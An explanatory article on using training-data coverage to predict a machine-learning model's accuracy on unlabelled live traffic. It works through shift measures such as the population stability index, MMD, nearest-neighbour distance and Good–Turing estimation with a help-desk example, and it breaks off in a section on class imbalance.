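# Training-data coverage as a predictor of how a model performs on live traffic

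## Why coverage is used in place of measured accuracy

Developers train a machine-learning model on inputs paired with correct answers, called labels, and adjust the model until its outputs mostly match those labels. After deployment, the model receives live traffic, meaning inputs from real users or sensors, which arrive without labels. The people who run the system can see the model's answers but usually cannot tell whether they are right, so many of them use coverage as a proxy for accuracy. Coverage is the share of live traffic that resembles examples in the training data, and they assume that errors are likely on poorly covered inputs.

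### What a held-out score describes

Before release, developers measure accuracy by setting aside part of the labelled data, training on the rest, and scoring the model on the held-out part. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish this test sharply from deployment, where labels are typically not available when the model makes a prediction. A random split gives the training and held-out parts the same mix of inputs and answers, so the score is a sound estimate of accuracy on new inputs from that mix, the training distribution. The score describes live traffic only if live traffic has the same mix, and the split does not test whether it does.

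Accuracy is one of several error measures. For a model that decides whether a message is urgent, the common ones are:

- Accuracy: the share of all messages that the model gets right.
- Precision: among the messages that the model flags as urgent, the share that really are.
- Recall: among the urgent messages, the share that the model flags.
- False positive rate: among the messages that are not urgent, the share that the model flags anyway.

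In this hypothetical example with made-up figures, a company uses a classifier to sort help-desk messages into queues. The company trained it on 10,000 messages, but the traffic has since changed, and some users now paste in logs, which are blocks of machine-generated error text.

| Kind of message | Training examples | Share of training data | Share of live traffic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
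| Short English | 8,000 | 80% | 50% | 96% |
| Long English | 1,500 | 15% | 20% | 92% |
| Spanish | 500 | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Pasted logs | 0 | 0% | 10% | 70% |

Expected accuracy is the average of the accuracies in each group, weighted by the group's share of messages. On the training mix it is 0.80 × 96 + 0.15 × 92 + 0.05 × 80 = 94.6%. On live traffic it is 0.50 × 96 + 0.20 × 92 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.10 × 70 = 89.4%. The classifier's accuracy within each group is the same in both calculations, so the change in weights alone nearly doubles the errors, from 5.4 to 10.6 per hundred messages. A real company would not have the full last column, because its held-out data would contain no pasted logs. It would learn the 70% figure only after someone had labelled pasted logs from live traffic.

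### Why live labels are late, costly or absent

In some tasks, labels become available without manual annotation. A navigation service that predicts an arrival time can compare it with the actual time when the trip ends. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022) calls such labels "natural labels."

In most of the systems that worry operators, the true outcome arrives late or not at all. Customers report fraudulent card charges days or weeks after the payment (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). For insurance claims the delay is months to years, and the outcome that a clinical model predicts may take years to appear. Where no outcome arrives, someone has to supply the correct answer. A help desk, for example, has to pay a person who knows the queues to read messages one at a time.

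Acting on a prediction can also make it impossible to check whether the prediction was correct. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment may never find out whether it was fraudulent. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that in clinics, the system's own recommendation may change what happens to the patient, so the outcome is no longer a clean test of the prediction. The same review describes a workaround by Coombs and colleagues, who used a language model to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and compared them with an imaging model's output. Such substitute labels introduce their own errors.

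Missing or late labels are a common problem, and the remedies are immature. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources. Fifteen report the problem and eight address it, using methods that include proxy measures. The review lists the reliability of those proxies as an open problem. Evidence for monitoring methods in general is thin. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate one in live production.

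### Three ways live traffic can change

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of an input X and its correct answer Y, that is, in how often each input occurs together with each answer. Three kinds matter here.

In input shift, or covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes while the correct answer for each input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Gruber and colleagues imagine a photographer who trains a model on animal pictures from European cities, including some zoo pictures of elephants and giraffes, and then uses it to label pictures from a safari. The correct label for a giraffe picture hasn't changed, but giraffes make up far more of the pictures.

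In label shift, also called prior probability shift, the class frequencies P(Y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. For example, when a company's login server fails, complaints about signing in may grow from a small share of messages to half of them, but the complaints are worded much as they were before.

In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes, so P(Y|X) changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a common example in credit scoring. After such a change, an applicant with the same file may pose a different risk. Usage varies somewhat, and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term only for cases in which either the mix of inputs or the mix of classes stays fixed.

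Without labels, some of these changes are harder to detect than others. Solozobov classes input shift as observable, label shift as partly observable through changed class ratios, and concept shift as unobservable. In an experiment on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, Solozobov injected artificial changes and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. The results support this classification. Proxy monitoring detected input shift and mixed shift in every monitoring window, but it missed concept shift when the mix of inputs stayed the same.

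Coverage also fails to detect changes in which label is correct. Suppose the help-desk company moves refunds from its billing team to its returns team. Every refund message still has many close matches in the training data, but the classifier now misroutes all refund messages because it learned to send them to billing.

### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of live traffic that resembles enough training examples. It depends on what counts as resemblance and how many examples are enough. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) uses tables of categorical data, where a record matches a pattern if it has the specified values, such as a given sex, age band and race. The paper counts the matching records and compares the count with a minimum, citing a statistical rule of thumb of about 30. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) applies the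 idea to any single input, which a dataset covers if it contains more than a chosen number of examples that represent the input.

In the help desk example, two messages count as similar if they are in the same group in the table. If one similar training example is enough to cover a message, the data cover everything except pasted logs, and coverage is 90%. If the company requires 1,000, the 500 Spanish examples are too few, and coverage falls to 70%. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the minimum is stated with it.

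Changes in the inputs, training-data coverage and model accuracy are separate matters. Long English messages have become more common, but the training data include 1,500 examples of them, and the classifier gets 92% of these messages right. A group can also be poorly covered when nothing has changed. If one message in a thousand is in Portuguese in both the training data and live traffic, the company still has only ten examples to learn from. *Representation Bias in Data* states that training data should follow the production mix and also include enough examples from rare regions.

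*Test-Time Coverage* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction in a method for choosing driving data. Coverage is what content the training data should include, and distribution is how often that content should appear. The method determines both from unlabelled recordings of the setting where the system will drive.

### From low coverage to expected errors

The case for the proxy runs in three steps:

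1. Some live inputs differ from the training inputs.
2. Models make more errors on inputs that resemble few training examples.
3. Errors therefore concentrate in the poorly covered part of live traffic, and low coverage marks where they lie.

An operator can check without labels whether live inputs differ from the training data. The empirical assumption that models make more errors on unfamiliar inputs may hold for one model and task but not for another.

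Learning theory gives only limited support for using coverage in place of measured accuracy. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) explains that a trained model comes with a probabilistic guarantee about its average error on inputs from the training distribution. The guarantee may not hold for an input that the data do not represent, but the model can still predict that input correctly. In the paper's toy example, a classifier with over 90% accuracy on its test set is given two inputs far from any training data, and it gets one right and the other wrong. Its prediction for another input is doubtful despite good coverage, because the input sits in a dense region where neighbouring examples have conflicting labels.

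Experiments show a link between coverage and accuracy. Asudeh and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict re-offending from sex, age, race and marital status, using a dataset of 6,889 people that the news organisation ProPublica had published. Accuracy on a random test set was 76%. With no Hispanic women in the training data, accuracy on a test group of 20 Hispanic women was below 50%. Accuracy for this group rose as the researchers added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

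The same experiment shows that coverage and accuracy can be only loosely related. When the researchers left two other groups out of the training data, accuracy was 39% for women of "other races" and 59% for men of "other races". Both groups had zero coverage, so coverage cannot explain the 20-point gap. Asudeh and colleagues attribute it to the men's greater similarity to the rest of the training data. The samples are also small, and in a test group of 20, one person changes the accuracy by five points.

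*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) reports results for image models that count cells and nodes. In both tasks, error had a correlation of 0.97 with the distance from test samples to their nearest training samples. Because that distance is averaged over the test samples, the result supports using coverage to predict overall error more than using it to find individual mistakes. Shahbazi and Asudeh scored individual inputs and found that errors rose with the scores across a range of classification and regression tasks. But their scores combine poor representation with disagreement among nearby labels, so the trend does not isolate the effect of coverage.

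In the help-desk example, the assumption holds by construction. Spanish messages and pasted logs make up 30% of live traffic and produce 7.0 of the 10.6 errors per hundred messages. A coverage warning with a minimum of 1,000 examples would therefore flag about two thirds of the errors. For every hundred messages, it would also flag 23 that were sorted correctly and miss the 3.6 errors in well-covered English. The coverage figure of 70% is not an estimate of accuracy, which is 89.4%. False alarms are a practical concern, and the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) is designed to avoid them by responding only to changes that make a model worse.

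### Coverage by training data and coverage by an evaluation set

An evaluation set is the labelled data that developers use to test a model before release. People often confuse its coverage of live traffic with that of the training data. A gap in the training data can make the model itself worse, whereas a gap in the evaluation set only makes the model's score misleading.

If the help-desk company tests its classifier on a labelled sample of live messages, the score drops from 94.6% to about 89.4%, but users see no difference. If it instead adds pasted logs to the training data, and accuracy on logs rises from 70% to 90%, live accuracy rises to 91.4%. The old held-out set would not show that gain because it contains no logs. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes the same two faults in benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models.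 A benchmark may weight easy and hard questions differently from the use that matters, or it may have so few questions at some level of difficulty that real progress there barely changes the score.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tested a search system on 1,851 synthetic questions and 165 questions from real users. One configuration placed the right source among its first five results for 82.0% of the synthetic questions and 52.7% of the real ones. The comparison left out another 157 user questions because they had no single fixed source page to grade against, leaving a wide gap in the two categories users asked about most, class schedules and course electives.

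Coding agents edit and run software on a user's behalf. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared 14,603 live coding requests from June and July 2026 with SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing software projects. The requests covered a broader range of work than SWE-bench, which concentrates on programming and bug fixing. This finding is about the benchmark and does not show what the agents' training data contained.

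Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, addressed coverage in both evaluation and training data at the company T-Tech, where one language model now handles 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications. They sampled the evaluation set from about 100,000 monthly queries, aiming for variety while keeping prompt lengths, services and task types close to production. They used the same sampling strategy to draw roughly 20% of the examples for the model's general training from production logs, and took the rest from a public collection of Russian instructions. They also removed any overlap between the production examples and the benchmark, since it would inflate the score.

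## How the gap between training data and live traffic is measured

An operator who has the training inputs and a sample of live inputs can compare the two without labels. The population stability index and tests that compare whole distributions measure how much the mix of inputs has changed. Nearest-neighbour distance, combinatorial coverage and Good–Turing estimation come closer to measuring coverage, because they depend on whether the training data contains particular kinds of input.

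### The population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check whether current borrowers resemble the people whose records went into a scoring model. To compute it, an analyst sorts the inputs into groups, such as income bands, and finds each group's share of the training data and of live traffic. The index is a sum over the groups:

PSI = Σ (live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

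No term can be negative, because a group that grows makes both factors positive and a group that shrinks makes both negative. The index is zero only when all shares are identical. For the help-desk classifier, the terms are:

| Kind of message | Training share | Live share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English | 80% | 50% | 0.141 |
| Long English | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| Spanish | 5% | 20% | 0.208 |
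| Pasted logs | 0% | 10% | infinite |

The first three rows add up to 0.363, but the last one divides by zero and makes the index infinite. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that this happens whenever a group appears in only one of the two datasets. An analyst can make the index finite by replacing the zero with a small floor. With a floor of 0.01%, pasted logs contribute 0.690 and the index is about 1.05. With a floor of 0.1%, they contribute 0.456 and the index is about 0.82. The difference of 0.23 comes entirely from the choice of floor.

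By convention, a population stability index below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 requires investigation, and one above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis, who also coined the index's name. Lewis gave the numbers in an example, without deriving them from a statistical test. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people apply the cut-offs without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

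The help-desk index is above 0.25 with either floor, even without the logs. When the gap is smaller, the choice of floor can decide whether the index is high enough to prompt an investigation. A new group with 3% of live traffic contributes 0.17 with the smaller floor, which is high enough, but just under 0.10 with the larger one.

Fixed cut-offs also ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, random variation still makes the index positive, and its average is roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of live inputs. With ten groups and 50 inputs that is 9/50, or 0.18, which is already in the range for investigation. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings and counted how often the index reached 0.25:

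| Live inputs | Groups | No change | True index of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2.3% | 25.4% |
| 50 | 10 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 10 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

Potgieter and colleagues count the low figure in the bottom right as a failure because the rule rarely flags a moderate change. That is debatable, since a true index of 0.10 is well below 0.25 and an accurate estimate should also stay below 0.25. The false alarms in small samples are a clearer flaw in the rule.

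Daily monitoring produces more of these false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a census dataset with 14 features, using ten groups per feature and a cut-off of 0.2. Every daily batch came from the reference data, so any alarm was false. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 inputs, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on about 12 days with batches of 150. With batches of 250, it averaged less than one false alarm a month.

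Even with plenty of data, the index measures how much the mix of messages has changed, not how well the training data covers live traffic. Swapping the training and live columns in the help-desk table leaves the index the same, even though pasted logs would then have disappeared from live traffic and could cause no errors there. The index also ignores how many examples each share represents. Spanish messages at 5% of the training data contribute the same amount whether the company has 500 or 500,000 of them.

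du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. In the help-desk example it is 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.70, and an empty group causes no trouble. (Coverage with a minimum of 1,000 examples is also 70%, but only by coincidence.)

### Tests on whole distributions

Analysts often compute the stability index for one feature at a time, which can hide a change in how features combine. Suppose that in both the training data and live traffic, half of the messages are in Spanish and half are long. If the Spanish messages are the long ones in training but the short ones in live traffic, neither share changes. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* that comparing single features cannot detect this change.

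Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the features together. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any function from a restricted set. In practice, an analyst chooses a similarity function, called a kernel, and averages it over pairs of inputs. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives the squared discrepancy as:

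MMD² = average similarity within live + average similarity within training − 2 × average similarity between live and training

If the two distributions match, inputs are as similar across the datasets as within them, and the terms cancel on average. A common measure of similarity is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs. It is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls, and *Drift-to-Action Controllers* sets σ² to the median squared distance in a sample of both datasets.

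The help-desk calculation is easier with a cruder kernel that sets the similarity to 1 for two messages of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Two random live messages are of the same kind with probability 0.34, two random training messages with probability 0.665, and one random message from each dataset with probability 0.44. The squared discrepancy is therefore 0.34 + 0.665 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.125.

With this kernel, the result equals the sum of the squared differences in share. Short English accounts for 0.09 of the 0.125 and pasted logs for only 0.01. A kind of message missing from the training data that makes up 10% of live traffic counts no more than a familiar kind whose share rose by ten percentage points. A large discrepancy may therefore have little to do with missing training data.

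A discrepancy of 0.125 has no natural scale to show whether it is large, so analysts usually judge it with a permutation test. They pool the two datasets, split the inputs at random into two new sets, and recompute the discrepancy, repeating the split many times. They conclude that the distributions differ if few of the random splits produce a value as large as the original.

An exact calculation compares every pair of inputs, which is too slow for large datasets. Pullu and colleagues ran the exact version on at most 3,000 rows and used a faster approximation for a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They added artificial changes to the data and tested successive segments of it. In the stronger setting, the approximation flagged 80.4% of the changed segments and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. When the changes altered fewer than 0.6% of rows, it could not reliably tell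 the two apart. The comparison included an outcome column the researchers had constructed, so these rates may not hold when only inputs are monitored.

In the same study, irrelevant columns caused the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to flag every segment, whether or not it had changed. The test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. Some columns resembled identification numbers and differed between the samples for reasons unrelated to the injected changes.

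The ranking was reversed in Singh's simulations, which shifted one feature, age, by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of days, while maximum mean discrepancy with default settings almost never did, probably because its kernel uses distance across all 14 features, and a change in one has little effect on that distance.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from live ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

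1. Take equal numbers of training and live inputs, and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set part of the collection aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the part set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with 50%, the expected result if the two distributions are the same.

In the help-desk example, the best way to guess a message's source from its kind alone is to label short English messages "training" and all others "live". This is right for 80% of training messages and 50% of live ones, an accuracy of 65%. On 1,000 held-out messages, random guessing would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so 65% is clear evidence that the training data and live traffic differ.

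The classifier also shows which kinds of messages differ in frequency between live traffic and training data. Spanish messages are 20% of live traffic and 5% of training data, so a well-calibrated classifier gives a Spanish message an 80% probability of being live. Dividing 80% by the remaining 20% gives a density ratio of 4, meaning Spanish messages are four times as common in live traffic as in training. The ratio is infinite for pasted logs because the training data contains none.

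The result depends on how well the classifier learns. Singh used logistic regression, a simple model, and it detected the larger shifts in age on at most 46% of days. A classifier may also succeed by detecting a harmless difference. If the training data contained thousands of French messages and live traffic contained none, the classifier could identify many training inputs by their language, even if the training data covered every live message.

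### Why large samples make trivial differences significant

A significance test measures whether chance alone could plausibly explain a difference, and chance variation shrinks as samples grow. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies whether an input came from the training data or live traffic 51% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. With 100 held-out inputs, the standard deviation due to chance is 5 percentage points, so the extra point could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 inputs, it is half a point, and the result is significant at the usual 5% level. With a million, it is 0.05 points, so the same result is 20 standard deviations above chance, even though the two distributions are no further apart.

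du Pisanie and colleagues show the problem with a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and are 50.5% men in a later sample of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a probability of 0.15% for a difference at least this large arising by chance, so a bank that followed the test would declare its population unstable. The stability index for the same change is about 0.0001. Two periods of real traffic almost never have exactly the same mix, so a test with enough data will nearly always find a difference.

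An operator with a lot of data therefore needs to know the size of a change as well as its statistical significance. Classifier accuracy and overlap both measure size. du Pisanie and colleagues also propose an average effect size, which divides each group's change in share by a standard deviation that does not depend on sample size. For the bank it is 0.01, far below their suggested threshold of 0.1. But the average weights each group by its training share, so a group absent from the training data has a weight of zero. The help-desk example scores about 0.66, but pasted logs contribute nothing to that score because they are a new group.

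Potgieter and colleagues keep the significance test, but the bank first decides how large a change in any group's share it will tolerate. The test raises an alarm only if the evidence points to a larger change. Its cut-off also depends on the sample size and the number of groups. However, the underlying statistic divides by each group's training share, so it still fails when live traffic contains a group absent from the training data.

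### Distance to the nearest training examples

Nearest-neighbour methods measure how far each live input lies from the training data. They convert every input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs lie close together. Shahbazi and Asudeh describe earlier work in which an input counts as covered if enough training examples lie within a fixed radius of it. Their own method fixes the number of neighbours, k, finds the radius that contains them, and converts that radius into a probability that the data does not represent the input.

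For a fixed radius, the calculation is:

Coverage = share of live inputs whose k-th nearest training example lies within the radius

Suppose k is 3 and five live messages have their third-nearest training examples at distances of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. With a radius of 0.6, three of the five messages are covered, so coverage is 60%. With a radius of 1.0, it is 80%. Unlike a discrepancy for the whole dataset, this calculation identifies which messages are far from any training data, so an operator can send those to a person.

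The choice of embedding can matter more than the choice of radius. Suppose an embedding has one number for topic and one for language, and a live refund request arrives in Spanish. The training data contains an English refund request at a distance of 1 and a Spanish password request at a distance of 2. With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum of one example, the English refund request covers the live request. If another embedding gives language three times the weight, the English refund request moves to a distance of 3 and the Spanish password request becomes the nearest example at 2, so the live request is no longer covered.

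Which embedding is useful depends on whether the classifier can apply what it learned from English refund requests to Spanish ones, and the distances do not show whether it can.

Tabular data involves the same choice, though less visibly. Shahbazi and Asudeh scale numerical attributes from 0 to 1 and give each category its own column of zeros and ones. Under straight-line distance, two people who differ only in one categorical attribute are then about 1.41 apart, while two who differ only in income are at most 1 apart. The encoding therefore gives a change of category more weight than the full range of incomes.

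*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests, which compare whole distributions, can also give different results for the same data in different representations. Any reported distance or discrepancy should therefore include the name of the embedding used.

Shahbazi and Asudeh's method normally searches the training data for each new input. They also train a model to estimate the quantities needed to score an input, so an operator can do this without access to the data.

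### Combinations of values missing from training

Combinatorial coverage comes from software testing, where interactions among a small number of components cause nearly all failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, apply it to training data. An analyst chooses several factors, such as language and length, and divides any continuous factor into bands. The analyst then lists the combinations of values that occur in each dataset. Set difference combinatorial coverage is the share of live combinations that are absent from training:

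SDCC = combinations in live traffic but not in training / combinations in live traffic

Despite the name, a higher figure means worse coverage. Suppose live traffic contains short and long messages in both English and Spanish, which makes four pairs of values, and the training data contains every pair except long Spanish messages. The training data includes both languages and both lengths, so the measure is 0 for single values. For pairs it is 1/4, or 0.25, because one of the four is missing. Checking one feature at a time would not find this gap.

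The measure does not depend on how often a combination occurs. It is 0.25 whether long Spanish messages make up 1% or 40% of live traffic, and adding one such message to the training data lowers it to zero.

An operator who wants to know how much traffic is affected has to count the inputs that contain missing combinations, as well as the combinations themselves. Cody and colleagues compared upright training images of handwritten digits with sets of 10,000 images rotated by different angles. At both 15 and 60 degrees, 7% of the pairs of values in the rotated images were missing from the training images, a score of 0.07. But only 161 of the images at 15 degrees (1.6%) contained a missing pair, against 2,126 (21%) at 60 degrees.

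The choice of factors also determines what the measure can detect. Cody and colleagues used the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dense the image was, and its position in a representation learned by a neural network. Loops and density barely change when an image is rotated, and without the learned representation, the researchers found no correlation between the measure and the classifier's errors. An operator with unlabelled traffic could not use the digit, which is what the classifier is supposed to predict, or the loop factor, which follows from the digit.

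Adding factors makes gaps more likely to show up, but it also makes them harder to avoid, because an image counts as uncovered if even one of its pairs of values is missing from the training data. Each image contains six pairs with the four factors in the experiment, and would contain 190 with 20 factors.

### Good–Turing estimation

Good–Turing estimation works from a single sample and estimates how much of the underlying distribution the sample has missed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it also bears Alan Turing's name. It requires a way to sort inputs into kinds. The estimate is then:

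Unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / sample size

Suppose the help-desk company reads 1,000 messages and sorts them by product and problem. If 60 kinds of message appear exactly once, then an estimated 60/1,000, or 6%, of future messages will be of kinds not in the sample.

If one message is removed at random from the sample of 1,000, there is a 6% chance that its kind appeared only once and is therefore absent from the other 999. The next message to arrive relates to the full sample in nearly the same way, so the chance that its kind is absent from the sample is also about 6%.

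The estimate is accurate on average. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) cite an earlier proof that its bias is at most one divided by the sample size, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 messages. They show that in the worst case its average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the sample size, which corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 points for 1,000 messages.

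A reliable upper limit on the unseen share needs a margin above the estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the method to kinds of failure that testers have not yet encountered. One of the upper limits it considers adds (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ)/n) to the estimate, where n is the sample size and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. For 1,000 messages and a 5% chance, this adds 16 percentage points, so the company could say only that the unseen share is probably below 22%. This limit applies when testers fix the sample size in advance, and they need a wider margin if they check repeatedly as results come in.

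Very small unseen shares are especially hard to estimate. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, although unseen rare kinds may well exist. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can estimate the unseen share with a small relative error for every distribution.

The method also works for rarely seen kinds, so it can estimate coverage when the minimum is more than one example. The same work gives the general rule that kinds seen exactly r times make up about (r + 1) × (number of kinds seen r + 1 times) / n of the distribution. Adding these terms for each r below the minimum estimates the share that belongs to kinds with too few examples. Suppose that, besides the 60 kinds seen once, 40 kinds appeared twice and 20 appeared three times. The estimated share with fewer than three examples is (60 + 80 + 60)/1,000,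 or 20%.

Free text has no obvious categories, so researchers often use software to group similar items into clusters. *UCS* (2026), a method for choosing the examples in a language model's prompt, treats each cluster as a category and estimates how many more clusters a larger sample would reveal. The estimate depends on how finely the software divides the data.

### Blind-spot mass

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, present Good–Turing estimation as a way to measure coverage before a model is deployed. They divide the conditions in which a system operates into states. For a wearable sensor, a state might combine an activity with the tilt of the device and the intensity of movement. Blind-spot mass is the share of the operating distribution that belongs to states with fewer than τ examples in the sample:

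B(τ) = total probability of all states that appear fewer than τ times

This quantity is one minus coverage, where τ is the minimum and two examples count as similar if they belong to the same state. As Pal and colleagues point out, it can be high even when a test for shift detects none.

Pal and colleagues measured blind-spot mass in two unrelated datasets. One contains 1,674 short recordings from wrist-worn sensors, covering 12 activities. The other contains 275 hospital admissions, which they sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. With a minimum of five examples, blind-spot mass was 0.949 in both. They take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed systems.

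The match is weak evidence, because the result depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the data. For the hospital data, 0.949 means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that appeared four times or fewer. The other 14 can involve at most two codes, since each of those codes appeared at least five times. With so few admissions and thousands of possible diagnoses, a high figure was almost inevitable.

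For the sensor data, Pal and colleagues reached 0.949 by using finer bands of tilt and intensity than in their other analyses. Sorted by activity alone, the recordings average about 140 per class. The paper lists counts for five activities, which have between 122 and 307 recordings each, so all of them would meet a minimum of five. In a public dataset of 1,533 recordings, adding tilt and intensity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and blind-spot mass also rose.

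Dividing states finely enough makes every recording unique and raises the Good–Turing figure to 1. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in text. When the researchers grouped short pieces of text very finely, nearly every piece became its own kind, and the figure stayed near 1 however many pieces they collected. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that finer states raise the figure, but they give no rule for when to stop dividing. A useful rule would separate two states only if the model needs separate examples to handle them, and applying it would require evidence about the model's errors.

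The paper also derives what it calls a "coverage-imposed accuracy ceiling":

Accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered states + B × accuracy on thinly covered states

For any model and any division of the data, overall accuracy is the average of accuracy on thinly covered inputs and accuracy on the rest, weighted by their shares of traffic. The blind-spot mass therefore limits overall accuracy only if accuracy on the thinly covered inputs is known. With a blind-spot mass of 0.949 and perfect accuracy elsewhere, overall accuracy is about 53% if the model gets half of the thinly covered inputs right, and about 91% if it gets 90% right. In the help-desk example with a minimum of 1,000, thinly covered messages make up 30% of traffic. Overall accuracy would be at most 70% if the classifier got all of those messages wrong, but it gets about 77% of them right and reaches 89.4% overall.

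Pal and colleagues did not use the Good–Turing formula for their reported values, despite the paper's title. They estimated each state's probability by its observed frequency in the sample, which gives every unseen state a probability of zero. With a minimum of one, blind-spot mass is by definition the unseen share, so this calculation returns zero for any dataset. With a minimum of five, it adds up the frequencies of states seen one to four times. The Good–Turing formula would also include states seen exactly five times, so its result would be the same or higher. The calculation therefore did not inflate the reported 0.949, but it left out the estimate of unseen states, which is the method's main attraction.

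Even a correct Good–Turing estimate describes only the distribution that produced the sample. If the help-desk company applied the method to its 10,000 training messages, using the four kinds in the table, it would find no kind that appears exactly once, so it would estimate an unseen share of zero. But pasted logs make up 10% of live traffic, because users began sending them after the company collected its data.

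The method also assumes that the examples are drawn independently. The 1,533 public recordings are not, because they come from only two people and each five-second recording overlaps the next by half. With such a sample, most states can appear familiar even if a third person would produce many new ones.

Once live traffic is available, the company can measure coverage directly, without Good–Turing estimation. With a sample of 1,000 live messages and a minimum of 1,000 training examples, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points.

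## Class imbalance in live traffic

Class imbalance means some classes are much more common than others. Operators often care most about rare classes, such as fraud, threats and signs of self-harm. A random sample of 1,000 live messages is enough to measure coverage to within a few percentage points, but it will probably contain no example of a class that makes up one message in 2,500. If an important class is rarer in live traffic than in testing, most of a classifier's alarms for that class can be false, even when the training data covers every live input well.

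### How a low base rate lowers precision

Suppose a company trains a classifier to flag messages about self-harm and tests it on 1,000 such messages and 1,000 harmless ones. It flags 900 of the self-harm messages and 10 of the harmless ones, so its recall is 90% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 1%. In live traffic, only 0.04% of messages concern self-harm. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same, but precision collapses:

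| | Balanced test | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Self-harm messages | 1,000 | 400 |
| True alarms | 900 | 360 |
| False alarms | 10 | 9,996 |
| Precision | 98.9% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |

The classifier separates the two classes as well as before, but each self-harm message now arrives with about 2,500 harmless ones. For a base rate π, the general formula is:

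Precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + FPR × (1 − π))

The problem does not show up in accuracy, which rises in live traffic. Nearly all live messages are harmless, and the classifier has a lower error rate on those than on harmful ones. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.96% accurate.

The company would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.036% to reach a live precision of 50% with the same recall. Its test is too small to confirm such a low rate, since 1,000 harmless messages would produce 0.36 false alarms on average. The company could not detect this problem from coverage either, because even with thousands of training examples close to every live message, more than 96% of the alarms would be false at the current false positive rate.

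### Correcting the flagged rate

Without live labels, the company cannot count self-harm messages directly, but it can count how many messages the classifier flags. That share combines true and false alarms:

Flagged share = recall × π + FPR × (1 − π)

Solving for the base rate gives:

π = (flagged share − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

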